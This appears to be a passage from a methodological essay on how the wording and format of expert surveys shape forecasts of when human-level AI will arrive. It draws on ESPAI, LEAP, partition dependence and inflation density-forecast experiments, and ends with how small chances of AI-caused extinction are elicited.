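One smooth curve could pass through all of these points except the last, because its value for 2100 cannot be both 70% and 90%. Dreksler and colleagues point out that respondents who gave years could not answer "never", which may have made their dates too early.

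Unlike ESPAI, this survey used calendar years and offered dates from the present to the end of the century. It also covered a different subject, so it is hard to say which difference removed the gap. But it does show that asking for a year does not always produce an earlier forecast than asking for a probability.

### Why the formats might differ

Zhang and colleagues end by calling for research into the cause of the gap. The published tables already allow rough tests of several explanations.

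People who are offered dates 10, 20 and 50 years away may assume that experts expect the event within that period, much as television viewers took the response options to show how much other people watched. A change in the 2019 survey happens to make this testable. Besides HLMI, Zhang and colleagues asked about narrower tasks, 18 of which had also been in the 2016 survey. For these tasks, the 2016 survey offered dates 10, 20 and 50 years away and the 2019 survey offered dates 1, 5 and 10 years away, so ten years went from being the nearest date to the furthest.

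The median probability that AI would do a task within ten years rose on all 18 tasks, from an average of 39% to 69%. Some of the increase was to be expected, as three years had passed and AI had improved. But respondents asked for years were given the same probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) in both surveys, and their median wait for a 50% chance shortened on only 11 tasks, lengthened on six and stayed the same on one. For telephone banking, the probability that AI would match human operators within ten years rose from 40% to 90%, while the wait for a 50% chance grew from six years to eight.

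To compare the formats task by task, we can draw a straight line between neighbouring median probabilities and find where it crosses 50%. With the distant dates used in the 2016 survey, respondents who gave probabilities had later estimates on 11 of the 16 comparable tasks, earlier ones on two and the same on three. With the near dates used in 2019, their estimates were later on only six of 19 tasks and earlier on 13, so the usual gap reversed. The 2019 survey also used a stricter definition, asking when a task would be achieved and made public rather than when it would be feasible, but that applied to both formats and should not have changed their order.

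This is the best evidence that the dates matter, though it is far from conclusive. Each median comes from between 10 and 29 people, the two surveys had different respondents, and nobody planned the comparison. Hints from the dates also cannot fully explain the answers. Respondents who saw 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL gave probabilities of 0%, 2% and 10%, so they were willing to place an event beyond the range offered.

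For HLMI, people asked for a probability gave lower estimates than people asked for a year, at early and late dates alike. The answers in years went from 10% after 5 years to 50% after 20, which implies a bit over 20% after 10 years. People asked for a probability gave 10% at 10 years, and their answers were also lower at 20 and 40 years. Unsure respondents might drift towards 50% on a 0 to 100 scale, but that doesn't fit this result, because it would make their probabilities too high for early dates and too low only for late ones.

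Anchoring on the low end of the scale fits better, though it doesn't explain why the gap reversed on the 2019 tasks. Respondents asked for a probability may start at 0% and adjust upward too little, which would make AI seem further away. Those asked for a year may start from today and adjust forward too little, which would make it seem closer. Together, these habits would produce a gap in the observed direction.

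**Round years.** Nearly every median in the year format is a round number, such as 5, 20 and 50 years for HLMI. In the survey on subjective experience, researchers and the public both chose 2030 for 10% and 2050 for 50%, although their average answers were decades apart. People may write those years when they have nothing more precise in mind. Rounding alone does not explain why the years would be too early rather than too late, and people round probabilities as well. But because medians in the year format nearly always land on round numbers, the exact doubling in ESPAI is partly luck.

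Some respondents may be reluctant to name far dates because writing "300 years" feels sillier than writing "5%". People who think HLMI is far off could easily give it a low probability, but might settle for 50 or 100 years when asked for a date. This would explain why the two formats conflicted only at the 90% point in the survey on subjective experience. It cannot explain why ESPAI's respondents put a 10% chance of HLMI 5 years away in one format and 10 years away in the other, since neither date is far. Some respondents also had no such reluctance, as at least 15% of those who wrote in years for a 90% chance of FAOL gave 500 years or more.

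About 200 ESPAI participants gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a higher chance within 10 years than within 20. A cumulative probability cannot fall, so Grace and colleagues removed these answers. Some of these participants probably thought the question asked about separate periods, the first ten years and then the next ten. Someone who made the same mistake but answered 10%, 20% and 30% would pass the check, and would seem to give HLMI a 30% chance by the last date when they meant 60%. Such answers would make the timelines estimated from the fixed-years format too late.

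Misreading may add to the HLMI gap, but it does not explain the gap for the retail salesperson. The median answers for that job were 50% for 2043 and 90% for 2073. These add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be chances for separate periods.

Of the five explanations, the best supported is that respondents read the dates in the question as hints. More than one explanation probably applies, and which matters most may vary with how far away the milestone seems.

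### An experiment to separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that a particular change to the question will move the answers, and a survey could assign those changes at random.

| Explanation | Change to the question | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Dates read as hints | Ask for the chance within 20 years as the first, middle or last of three dates | The probability rises as 20 years moves from first to last |
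| Pull from the bottom of the scale | Ask for the chance that HLMI will *not* exist within 20 years | The answers are again too low, which now makes HLMI look closer |
| Round years | Ask some people for a number of years and others for a calendar year | Answers pile up at 20 years in one group and at a year such as 2050 in the other |
| Reluctance to name far dates | Tell some people that answers of several centuries are common and welcome | The 90% point moves further out, and the 10% point hardly changes |
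| Misreading | State that each probability includes all earlier years, and give an example | The probabilities for the later dates rise |

A respondent with a settled belief would give the same answer, apart from rounding, whichever version of the question they saw. With about 400 people per version, two shares would rarely differ by more than seven percentage points by chance, so a survey the size of ESPAI could run several of these tests at once.

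Changing the dates alone cannot show whether respondents treat them as hints or anchor on them. As with the lists of options, the organisers could test this by telling some respondents that a computer picked the dates at random.

The test of reluctance is the weakest of the five. Telling people that late answers are common might lead even those who felt no reluctance to give later years. A better version would collect the answers in conversation, then ask people whether they had considered a later year and, if so, why they didn't give it. ESPAI's organisers already test new questions by having people think aloud as they answer, so they could add this with little extra work.

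## Setting the range and the width of the categories

ESPAI's organisers could ask for the whole distribution instead of fitting a curve to three points. They would list periods, such as "before 2035" and "2035 to 2059", and have respondents divide 100% among them. Economists call this a density forecast, and several central banks use it to measure households' inflation expectations. Experience with inflation surveys shows how much the choice of where each period begins and ends can affect the answers.

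### The pull towards equal shares

A person with no idea which of five things will happen may well give each of them 20%. People who do know something often seem to start from equal shares too, and then adjust them too little. The result is partition dependence. The probability that people give to a stretch of time depends on how many categories the designer has cut it into, even if nobody takes the list as a hint about what is normal. A simple model describes the effect:

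reported share = λ/n + (1 − λ) × believed share

Here n is the number of categories and λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. A respondent with λ = 0 reports exactly what they believe, and one with λ = 1 gives every category the same share whatever they believe.

The table shows the model's predictions under three versions of the question for an invented respondent with λ = 0.4 who gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving before 2035, 40% from 2035 to 2059 and 30% later.

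| Period | Belief | Three categories | Early period cut into three | Late period cut into three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 30% | 31% | 42% | 26% |
| 2035 to 2059 | 40% | 37% | 32% | 32% |
| 2060 or later | 30% | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| Year of the median | 2047 | 2047 | 2041 | 2053 |

With three categories, the early period gets 0.4/3 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 31%. Splitting that period into three makes five categories, and the early period's total rises to 3 × 0.4/5 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 42%. Reaching the median then takes another 8 of the middle period's 32 percentage points. If we spread those 32 points evenly over the period's 25 years, the median falls a quarter of the way through, in 2041. Splitting the late period instead puts the median in 2053. The respondent could have reported the same belief exactly in all three versions.

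If a stretch of time covers k of the n categories and the respondent gives it a probability b, the model's error is λ × (k/n − b). The error is zero when k/n equals b. The three-category version produces little error here only because k/n is one third, which is close to the respondent's 30%.

The error doesn't cancel out when a survey repeats the same categories every year. If the respondent's belief in arrival before 2035 rose from 30% to 50%, the reported share would rise by only 12 points, because the model multiplies every change by 1 − λ.

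Organisers can also use the model to estimate the original belief from the reported answers. Suppose one random group sees the three categories and reports 31.3% for the early period, and another sees the early period cut into three and reports 42%. The answers differ by 10.7 points and the early period's share of the categories differs by 26.7 points (three fifths minus one third), so λ is 10.7 divided by 26.7, or 0.4. Correcting for the pull then gives the original belief of 30%. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a 2008 paper on how analysts could reduce partition dependence, starts from a model of the same general form, a weighted mix of the evidence for an event and a prior belief.

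All of this assumes that λ is fixed, but it may not be. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models people as forming judgments by drawing a few mental samples and combining them with a prior that favours no outcome. In this model, people who know less have fewer samples, so the prior counts for more and λ is higher. If every category adds the same amount to the prior, λ also grows with the number of categories. A respondent with a λ of 0.4 for three categories would have about 0.53 for five, and the early share in the example would be 46% instead of 42%.

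### From hot Sundays to horse races

The psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that the pull toward equal probabilities appears even when a question lists no categories. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, which suggests two outcomes, and others for the probability that the week's hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. In the experiment that included this question, 49% of answers to the second kind of wording were exactly one divided by the number of outcomes, compared with 19% for the first kind.

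The effect also appeared when people had some evidence. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025), participants read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and estimated the applicant's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a comparison with all the applicants. The study repeated four of the original paper's five experiments with 603 Americans. Most of the results replicated, with weaker effects, but one question from the first experiment and a test involving real bets did not replicate consistently. The effect therefore seems real but less dependable than the original paper suggested.

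Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen ran five studies for *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). The first two found partition dependence both for separate events and for continuous quantities, a category that includes dates. The next two found that it shrank as people knew more about the subject. The last found it among leading experts in decision analysis, who collect such probabilities for a living.

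Researchers had earlier found a similar effect in fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. They proposed that listed causes come to mind more easily, that people are unsure which category a cause belongs to, and that people take the list as a hint about what the experimenter expects. Fox and Clemen found that these explanations could not fully account for their results. If they are right, telling respondents that the categories are arbitrary would remove only part of the effect.

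Asking for a range of probabilities does not seem to help. In two studies, *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same bias when untrained people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure.

Partition dependence also appears when money is at stake. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer, Fox and Langer, 2013) found it in a laboratory market and in an experiment on basketball and World Cup results, and found signs of it in trading on economic statistics. The paper also analysed 6.3 million horse-race starts from 1992 to 2001. According to Caltech, bettors rated long shots more highly when fewer horses were running, as expected if estimates are pulled towards an equal chance of 1/n for each of n horses. Each result might have another explanation, but no alternative the paper considered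 explains all four.

### What happened when economists moved the inflation scale

The closest large body of evidence for a question about dates concerns future inflation, which is also a continuous and uncertain quantity. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks households to divide 100% probability among ten categories. The outermost categories are deflation of 12% or more and inflation of 12% or more, with boundaries between them at −8, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 and 8%. Several other central banks have copied this scale.

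*Measuring Inflation Expectations* (Becker, Duersch and Eife, 2023) reports a survey from December 2021, when official inflation was 7.2%. About 1,300 Americans each saw one of 13 versions of the scale, roughly 100 people per version. The table gives the average forecast and the average uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation of each respondent's own distribution.

| Version | Range of the closed categories | Average forecast (%) | Average uncertainty (points) |
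|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted down by 12 | −24% to 0% | −0.32 | 3.78 |
| Shifted down by 4 | −16% to 8% | 4.31 | 3.30 |
| Standard | −12% to 12% | 5.56 | 3.08 |
| Shifted up by 4 | −8% to 16% | 6.59 | 3.38 |
| Shifted up by 12 | 0% to 24% | 8.15 | 3.54 |
| Quarter width | −3% to 3% | 2.61 | 1.07 |
| Half width | −6% to 6% | 4.55 | 1.84 |
| Double width | −24% to 24% | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Four times the width | −48% to 48% | 10.98 | 8.85 |

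Some of these differences come from arithmetic. On the scale shifted down by 12, all positive inflation falls into a single category, "0% or higher". Becker and colleagues assume that an open category is twice as wide as its neighbour, so this one would run from 0% to 8%, and somebody certain of inflation would be assigned a forecast of about 4%. The quarter-width scale has the same problem because its open top category starts at 3%.

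Adding up the probability on each side of a fixed point avoids that assumption. People who saw the standard scale gave deflation an average probability of 9%, compared with 36% for those who saw the scale shifted down by 12 and 3% for those who saw it shifted up by 12. The shifts apparently changed the probabilities people reported without changing what they thought about inflation. When the next question asked whether they expected inflation or deflation, only one of the 101 people in the standard group expected deflation, and shifting the scale made no significant difference to the answers or to people's single best guess of the inflation rate.

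Doubling the width of the categories roughly doubled average uncertainty, from 3.08 to 6.08 points. A respondent who expects inflation between 0% and 8% needs three categories on the standard scale, two on the double-width scale and one on the widest. But people used about six categories on average whatever the width. (A draft by Becker and colleagues three months earlier gave the figure as five.) Part of the doubling is arithmetic, because a ticked category adds more spread when it is wider. The probability that people gave to inflation between −8% and 8% changed less, falling from 68% on the standard scale to 61% on the double-width scale and 53% on the widest.

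The last four versions kept the range and changed only the number of categories near the middle, so they test partition dependence most directly. When Becker and colleagues divided the interval between −2% and 2% into more categories, its share of the probability rose from 13% to 17% in one version and 20% in another. When they merged the six categories between −8% and 8% into two, that interval's share fell from 68% to 59%.

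These results give a rough estimate of λ. The merger cut the stretch's share of the categories from six of ten to two of six, a drop of 27 percentage points, and the probability fell by 9.6 points, so λ is about 0.36. The version that split the middle into four gives 0.32, and another that merged four categories into two gives 0.53. These estimates are imprecise because each version had only 100 people, but 0.4 is a reasonable value for the invented respondent, at least for an American thinking about prices.

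In June 2022, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, repeated two of the changes with a panel of about 4,100 households. Moving the scale up by 4 points nearly halved the probability of deflation, from 7.1% to 3.7%. Splitting the middle of the scale raised the probability of inflation between −2% and 2% from 5.7% to 8.8%. Becker and colleagues stress that this proportional rise, a little over half, was nearly the same as in the United States. But the model uses percentage points, and by that measure the effect in Germany was less than half as strong.

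Neither financial literacy nor education made much difference. Professionals may be affected too. Glas and Hartmann found that when a long-running American survey of professional forecasters halved the width of its categories, the forecasters used only slightly more of them and their stated uncertainty dropped noticeably. In *Measuring inflation expectations*, the journal version of the experiments, Becker, Dürsch and Eife (2026) warn that density forecasts can produce spurious changes in uncertainty.

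### Letting respondents set the range

Economists have tried several ways to stop the scale from steering the answers, including fitting it to the respondent. Turkey's central bank first asks for a best guess, then centres equal-width categories on it. *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales* (Becker, Duersch and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments on households in which moving the scale closer to current expectations improved the quality of the answers.

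Surveys can also drop the categories. *Framing Effects in Consumer Expectations Surveys* (Pavlova, 2024) reports a German experiment from September 2020 that asked some households only for the lowest, highest and most likely inflation rate. Pavlova fitted a triangular distribution to the answers, which rises in a straight line from the lowest rate to the most likely and falls in a straight line to the highest. The average forecast was 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for households that saw the usual ten categories, and the average uncertainty was 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.8. But households asked for the three rates were twice as likely to skip the question (13.4% against 6.7%), and their answers were no more consistent with their separate best guesses.

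Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann (2025), in *A choice-based approach to the measurement of inflation expectations*, do not ask respondents to state probabilities as percentages. Respondents first give a minimum and a maximum for inflation, then repeatedly choose the more likely of two ranges. Someone who answers 0% and 20% is asked whether inflation is more likely to be below or above 10%. If they choose "above", the next split is at 15%, and if they then choose "below", the next is at 12.5%. The process stops when two successive splits are less than 1.5 points apart, and the last split is taken as the median. Repeating the process on each side of the median gives the quartiles.

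Under the model, this should work because the pull towards equal shares adds the same amount to both ranges, so it cannot change which seems likelier.

In surveys in the United Kingdom and the United States, respondents assigned a 2% to 4% probability to deflation with this method and 10% to 17% with the standard categories. American respondents were shown figures calculated from their own answers, without being told the source. Those who had used the new method agreed with the figures more often. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues also had participants draw numbers from a known distribution and report what they had seen. Answers given with the new method were closer to the true average and spread. They understated the chance of a negative number, while answers given with the standard categories greatly overstated it.

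### Choosing cut points for a timeline

Cut points for AI timelines have had much less testing. Neither ESPAI nor the 2019 survey of AI researchers assigned different dates at random. The two surveys offer some indirect evidence, but it is mixed.

Asking for probabilities by set dates divides the future into periods even when the survey lists no categories, so three dates make four periods. When the 2019 survey moved its dates closer, the number of periods within ten years rose from one to three. With λ = 0.4, that change would raise the reported ten-year probability by 20 points, two thirds of the rise the survey found. But the 2023 answers about FAOL do not fit the model. With the same λ, even someone certain that FAOL will never arrive would report 10%, 20% and 30% for the three dates, which is 10 to 20 points above the median answers. Perhaps the pull is weak when people write a separate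 probability for each date, and strong when they must divide 100% among listed periods.

A designer who lists periods has to decide how many come before mid-century and how many after. Even a list of decades involves this choice. If the options are "before 2030", each decade up to the 2090s, and "2100 or later", three of the nine categories come before 2050. A designer who wants more detail about the near future might instead offer "before 2030", "2030–2034", "2035–2039", "2040–2049", "2050–2074", "2075–2099" and "2100 or later", which puts four of seven before 2050. A respondent who gives HLMI an even chance by 2050, with λ = 0.4, would report 43% on the first list and 53% on the second. Researchers using the first list could therefore report that experts think HLMI probably won't arrive before 2050, while those using the second could report that it probably will.

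Becker and colleagues recommend equal widths for inflation, because narrow categories attract extra probability. They also found that unequal widths can accidentally produce two peaks in an answer. Of 1,279 American responses, 112 had one peak as typed but two after the analysts divided each probability by the width of its category. A timeline question with growing widths would have the same problem. But equal widths are harder to defend for dates, since the 2080s probably matter much less to most respondents than the 2030s do. Under the model, the categories should be equally likely, which will rarely make them equally wide.

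For the AI researcher described at the start, whose median year for HLMI is 2045, the equally likely categories would be "by 2033", "2034–2041", "2042–2055", "after 2055" and "never", each with 20%. Because equal shares are the right answer, that researcher would report their beliefs correctly whatever their λ. But somebody with no beliefs who divided their probability equally would give the same answer. A survey that fits its categories to the expected result will therefore tend to get that result, even from respondents who are guessing. The sensible remedy is to give a random half of the sample a second list with different cuts. If the two lists produce the same curve, the respondents are probably reporting beliefs they already held.

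The first cut can be too early or too late. In a five-category question with λ = 0.4, no category can get less than 8%, so a respondent who thinks there is a 2% chance of HLMI before 2030 would report about 9% if "before 2030" were a category of its own. A later first cut avoids this, but if expected timelines shorten so much that more than half of the probability lands in the first category, analysts can no longer locate the median. Inflation scales have had a similar problem at the top end. In March 2022, households in the New York survey put more than a fifth of their probability in the top category, up from under 7% between 2017 and 2019. Because changing the cuts breaks the comparison with earlier years, Becker and colleagues suggest using the old and new scales at the same time for a while, on separate parts of the sample, so that the two series can be linked.

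Asking respondents to set their own range would avoid most of these decisions. For example, in the repeated-choice method, a respondent whose median is 2045 might name 2028 and 2108 as the earliest and latest possible years. The questions would split the range at 2068, 2048, 2038 and 2043, and the method would settle on 2045 after these four choices if it stopped once two consecutive splits were less than three years apart. Someone with the same median who names 2528 as the latest year would need seven choices. The extra questions are a small burden. A bigger problem is that respondents may interpret "latest possible" loosely. Economists who study income expectations have warned against treating people's stated lowest and highest values as hard limits. A respondent who thinks HLMI may never arrive also has no latest year to give, so the survey would have to ask about "never" first.

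## Leaving room for "never" and for very late dates

When a survey offers a list of date ranges, the last range covers everyone who expects AI after the final cutoff. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who include many leading researchers, when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 answers. Nobody chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never".

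### What an open top category hides

According to the bioethics news site BioEdge, Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that about 92% of the Fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. One respondent's comment fits this conclusion: "Centuries most likely. But not never." However, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who is worried about the risks of AI, had also ticked "more than 25 years". In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe objected that an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom would have predicted Etzioni's result. More than half of the respondents to that survey thought it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level AI. Someone expecting superintelligence in 2045 and someone expecting it in 2600 would have given Etzioni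 the same answer.

Calculating a mean requires a number for every answer, and "more than 25 years" isn't a specific number. If 30% of a sample ticks "after 2100", an analyst who treats that as 2150 will get a mean 105 years earlier than one who treats it as 2500. The median depends only on the order of the answers, so it can still be calculated as long as fewer than half of them lie beyond the last cutoff. In Etzioni's survey 92.5% did, so we know only that the median Fellow expected to wait more than 25 years. The survey also couldn't detect changes of mind within that category. If everyone in it had moved their forecast from 2300 to 2060, a repeat of the survey a year later would have found no change.

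Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reports medians later than the last date respondents could choose. He asked 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of a news website for the dates by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The options were 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". For 90%, the published medians are 2109 for the AI researchers and 2118 for the robotics researchers. Walsh says he interpolated between the two nearest dates, but the list has no date after 2100, so these medians must depend on an assumed end to the "after 2100" category, which the paper does not give. The answers show only that both medians fall after 2100. The website readers' median was 2060, so the experts' medians were at least 40 years later, and the paper's figure of "around half a century" depends partly on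 the assumed end date.

### A few answers in the millions

Free entry has no last category, so very late answers are recorded in full, and a few of them can dominate the mean. In the 2023 ESPAI round, the mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000, while the median was 70.

The cause is that Grace and colleagues recorded 100 million years for anyone who typed "never" or "infinity". Three such entries among the roughly 390 people who gave years for FAOL are enough to produce an average of about 770,000 years. For a 90% chance of HLMI, Adamczewski gives a mean of 457,000 years, which is what four such entries among the 875 respondents would produce. For a 50% chance, the median was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. That mean is too low to include a single "never", but one person who typed a million years would account for most of it.

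These averages carry almost no information about the respondents, because they depend on the number that stands in for "never". With a billion instead of 100 million, the mean wait for FAOL would have been nearly eight million years. The survey's published dates avoid this problem because Grace and colleagues average probabilities, not years. A respondent who answers "never" contributes a probability of zero to every year, which lowers the average of 875 curves by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. Adamczewski looked for a way to combine the years themselves and could make only the median work, because it treats "never" as the latest answer, whatever number is recorded for it.

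Curve fitting can still erase a "never" given only for the highest probability. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 60, and writes "never" for 90%. The best-fitting gamma curve passes through the first two points and continues towards 100%, crossing 90% after about 135 years. The "never" is entered as 90% at 100 million years, where the curve is at 100%, and this adds only a small error to the fit. The respondent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that HLMI never comes, but is averaged in as if certain that it will. Zhang and colleagues, who fitted the same kind of curve, think this is probably part of the reason their group forecast rose so steeply, and they advise caution about its far end.

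### Ways of letting people say "never"

A few ESPAI respondents wrote "never", although the survey had no explicit option for it. The survey in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) did. In 2012 and 2013 they surveyed 170 people from four groups, including participants in two sets of conferences and the most cited AI researchers. For each of three probabilities, respondents either picked a year from a menu running from 2012 to 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". Müller and Bostrom also published votes from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where "never" was the last category on a list.

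| Survey | How people could answer "never" | Share who did |
|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Last of five categories | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Tick box beside a menu of years | 1.2% for a 10% chance, 4.1% for 50%, 16.5% for 90% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | Last of four categories | 25% |
| ESPAI on HLMI, 2023 | By typing it into a field meant for a number | None for a 50% chance, about 0.5% for 90% |

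The surveys asked different people about different milestones, so the response format can't explain every difference. AI@50, for instance, asked about simulating every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom's survey and ESPAI are the most useful to compare, since both asked for dates at the same three probabilities. Müller and Bostrom's milestone was easier, a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, so "never" ought to have been rarer in their survey, but it was about 36 times as common at the 90% level. Ten years of AI progress separate the two surveys, and the earlier one included many philosophers, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some ESPAI respondents who would have ticked a "never" box probably wrote a few hundred years instead or left the field blank.

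A "never" box for each probability (10%, 50% and 90%) also gives a rough measure of how likely people think "never" is. Someone who ticks the box for 90% must think the chance of "never" is more than 10%, and the same reasoning applies to the other two levels. If everyone who ticked the box for a low probability also ticked it for the higher ones, 2 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents put the chance of "never" above 90%, another 5 put it between 50% and 90%, and another 21 between 10% and 50%.

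Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians and means, which makes the results earlier. For a 90% chance, the median of 2075 covers only the 142 people who named a year. Counting the 28 who ticked "never" as the latest answers would move the median to about the 60th percentile of those 142, at 2075 or later. For a 50% chance the correction is tiny, because only 7 people ticked "never". Even with the menu's upper limit, very late answers could still raise the means considerably. For a 50% chance, the mean was 2081 and the median 2040, and one respondent picking 5000 instead of 2100 would have moved the mean by about 18 years.

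Some respondents who thought HLMI impossible may not have ticked the "never" box. In an earlier question, 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, said that no method would ever contribute to developing HLMI. Only 2 people ticked "never" for a 10% chance, so most of the 30 either named a year or skipped the question. Perhaps they rejected the listed research methods but still thought HLMI possible.

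Putting "never" at the end of a list is simpler still, and it separates sceptics from people who expect a long wait. But respondents who can tick only one option cannot express a 30% chance of "never". The options also have to be clear. Another AI@50 question, about understanding the brain well enough to simulate thought, had "within the next 100 years or more" as its last dated option. Read literally, that option covers every possible date, and 29% chose it.

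On the forecasting platform Metaculus, people draw a probability distribution over a range of dates, and the question writer decides whether the ends of the range are open or closed. With a closed upper bound, all the probability has to fall inside the range, so forecasters can't assign any to the event never happening. With an open upper bound, they can place probability beyond the last date, and the question can resolve there. For example, a question about when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly resolved as "> March 29, 2022" because none had flown by then. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus tells writers to choose open bounds if there is even a small chance of a value outside the range, and to make the range no wider than necessary.

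An open upper bound still combines "very late" with "never", but this matters less when the bound is far away. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has an upper bound in December 2199. When the question had about 1,500 forecasters, the community's median was 2030 and it put 1.7% probability beyond the bound. Forecasters who draw a curve may focus on where its peak should be and give little thought to the probability beyond the bound.

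### AGI before 2100, and if so, when

A separate first question makes people consider "never" before they give a date. LEAP took that approach in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), set out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

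- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system exists. They then forecast the year, assuming it happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80%, and the experts' median forecasts for the year were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

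The remaining 20% covers AGI after 2100, no AGI at all, and AGI that most panellists refuse to recognise. LEAP is due to run for only three years, so respondents also had to imagine a panel still voting in 2050 or 2090. The yes-or-no form might also pull answers towards 50%. Under the model of equal shares in the previous section, a pull of 0.2 would turn a belief of 87.5% into a reported 80%.

To remove the condition, we multiply each conditional probability by the probability that the condition holds:

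P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, given before 2100)

| Year | If it happens before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the conditional estimates of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. For superforecasters, multiplying by the same 0.8 gives a 40% chance by 2047.

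These figures are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people. Suppose three panellists put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the probability that it arrives by 2050, given that it arrives before 2100, at 50%, 30% and 80% respectively. Multiplying the two medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. But multiplying each panellist's own two probabilities gives unconditional forecasts of AGI by 2050 of 25%, 24% and 76%, and their median is 25%.

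The problem disappears if the panellists rank in the same order on both questions, because the same person then gives the median answer each time. The two orders are likely to be similar here, since people who doubt that AGI will arrive this century probably also expect it late. The 40% figure may therefore not be far off. The institute could find out by multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

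The institute's article states the condition in its text, but the heading above the result omits it and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Most readers would take that to mean an even chance by 2050, whereas the experts' answers imply that AGI by then is less likely than not. The 2050 figure also looks close to ESPAI's 2047, but ESPAI's figure does not assume that HLMI will arrive. The comparable LEAP figure is the late 2050s, though the two milestones still differ because HLMI includes physical work.

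The distortion grows as the first answer falls. If the experts had given AGI only a 50% chance before 2100, the unconditional median would have moved to the end of the century. If they had given it 10%, there would have been no unconditional median this century, though the conditional median could still have been 2050. A heading such as "Experts give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 and 80% by 2100" would be no longer than the original and would change with the first answer.

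## Asking about small chances of catastrophe

Many answers to questions about catastrophe fall near the bottom of the scale. On a line from 0% to 100%, every chance from 1 in 200 down to 1 in a trillion fits into the first half of a percentage point, so respondents have almost no room to distinguish between such chances.

### What happens near 0%

Few people use every whole number when they answer in percentages. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari report in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010) that respondents usually answer in steps of 1 near the two ends of the scale and in steps of 5 elsewhere, with an extra cluster at 50%. Someone who rounds this way and thinks an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance must choose between 0%, which suggests the event is impossible, and 1%, which is 100 times too high. If they see 1% as the smallest answer that still means "possible", they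 will write 1%.

Answers of 50% can distort the average estimate of a small risk. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who write 50 mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of, roughly, "who knows?". If 90 people out of 100 put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the other ten write 50% because they have no idea, the average is 5.9%, although the median is still 1%.

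In 1997, interviewers asked American 15- and 16-year-olds for the percent chance that they would die within the next year. The average answer was close to 20%, while the real figure was below 0.1%. Some of the excess came from teenagers who answered 50%.

Errors near the bottom of the scale are also lopsided. Nobody can answer below zero, so anyone who misjudges a tiny chance by a few percentage points must overestimate it. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021), in *Individual Differences in the Perception of Probability*, note that experiments have often found that people overestimate the chance of unlikely events, though estimates were unbiased on average in some settings and too extreme in others.

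Asking about a very unlikely event may also raise people's estimates of its probability. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a plan for the Forecasting Research Institute's next studies, Morris (2023) explains that people mostly treat such events as impossible but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. If so, a question about extinction inflates estimates of the risk in any response format.

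### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The institute's public survey of college graduates also asked about extinction caused by AI. The graduates' median estimate of the chance by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Their 5% for extinction from any cause also lay between the other two groups' answers.

In the follow-up, respondents saw ten events with known probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), before filling in a one-in-X blank. The median estimate for AI-caused extinction was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than the first answer. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

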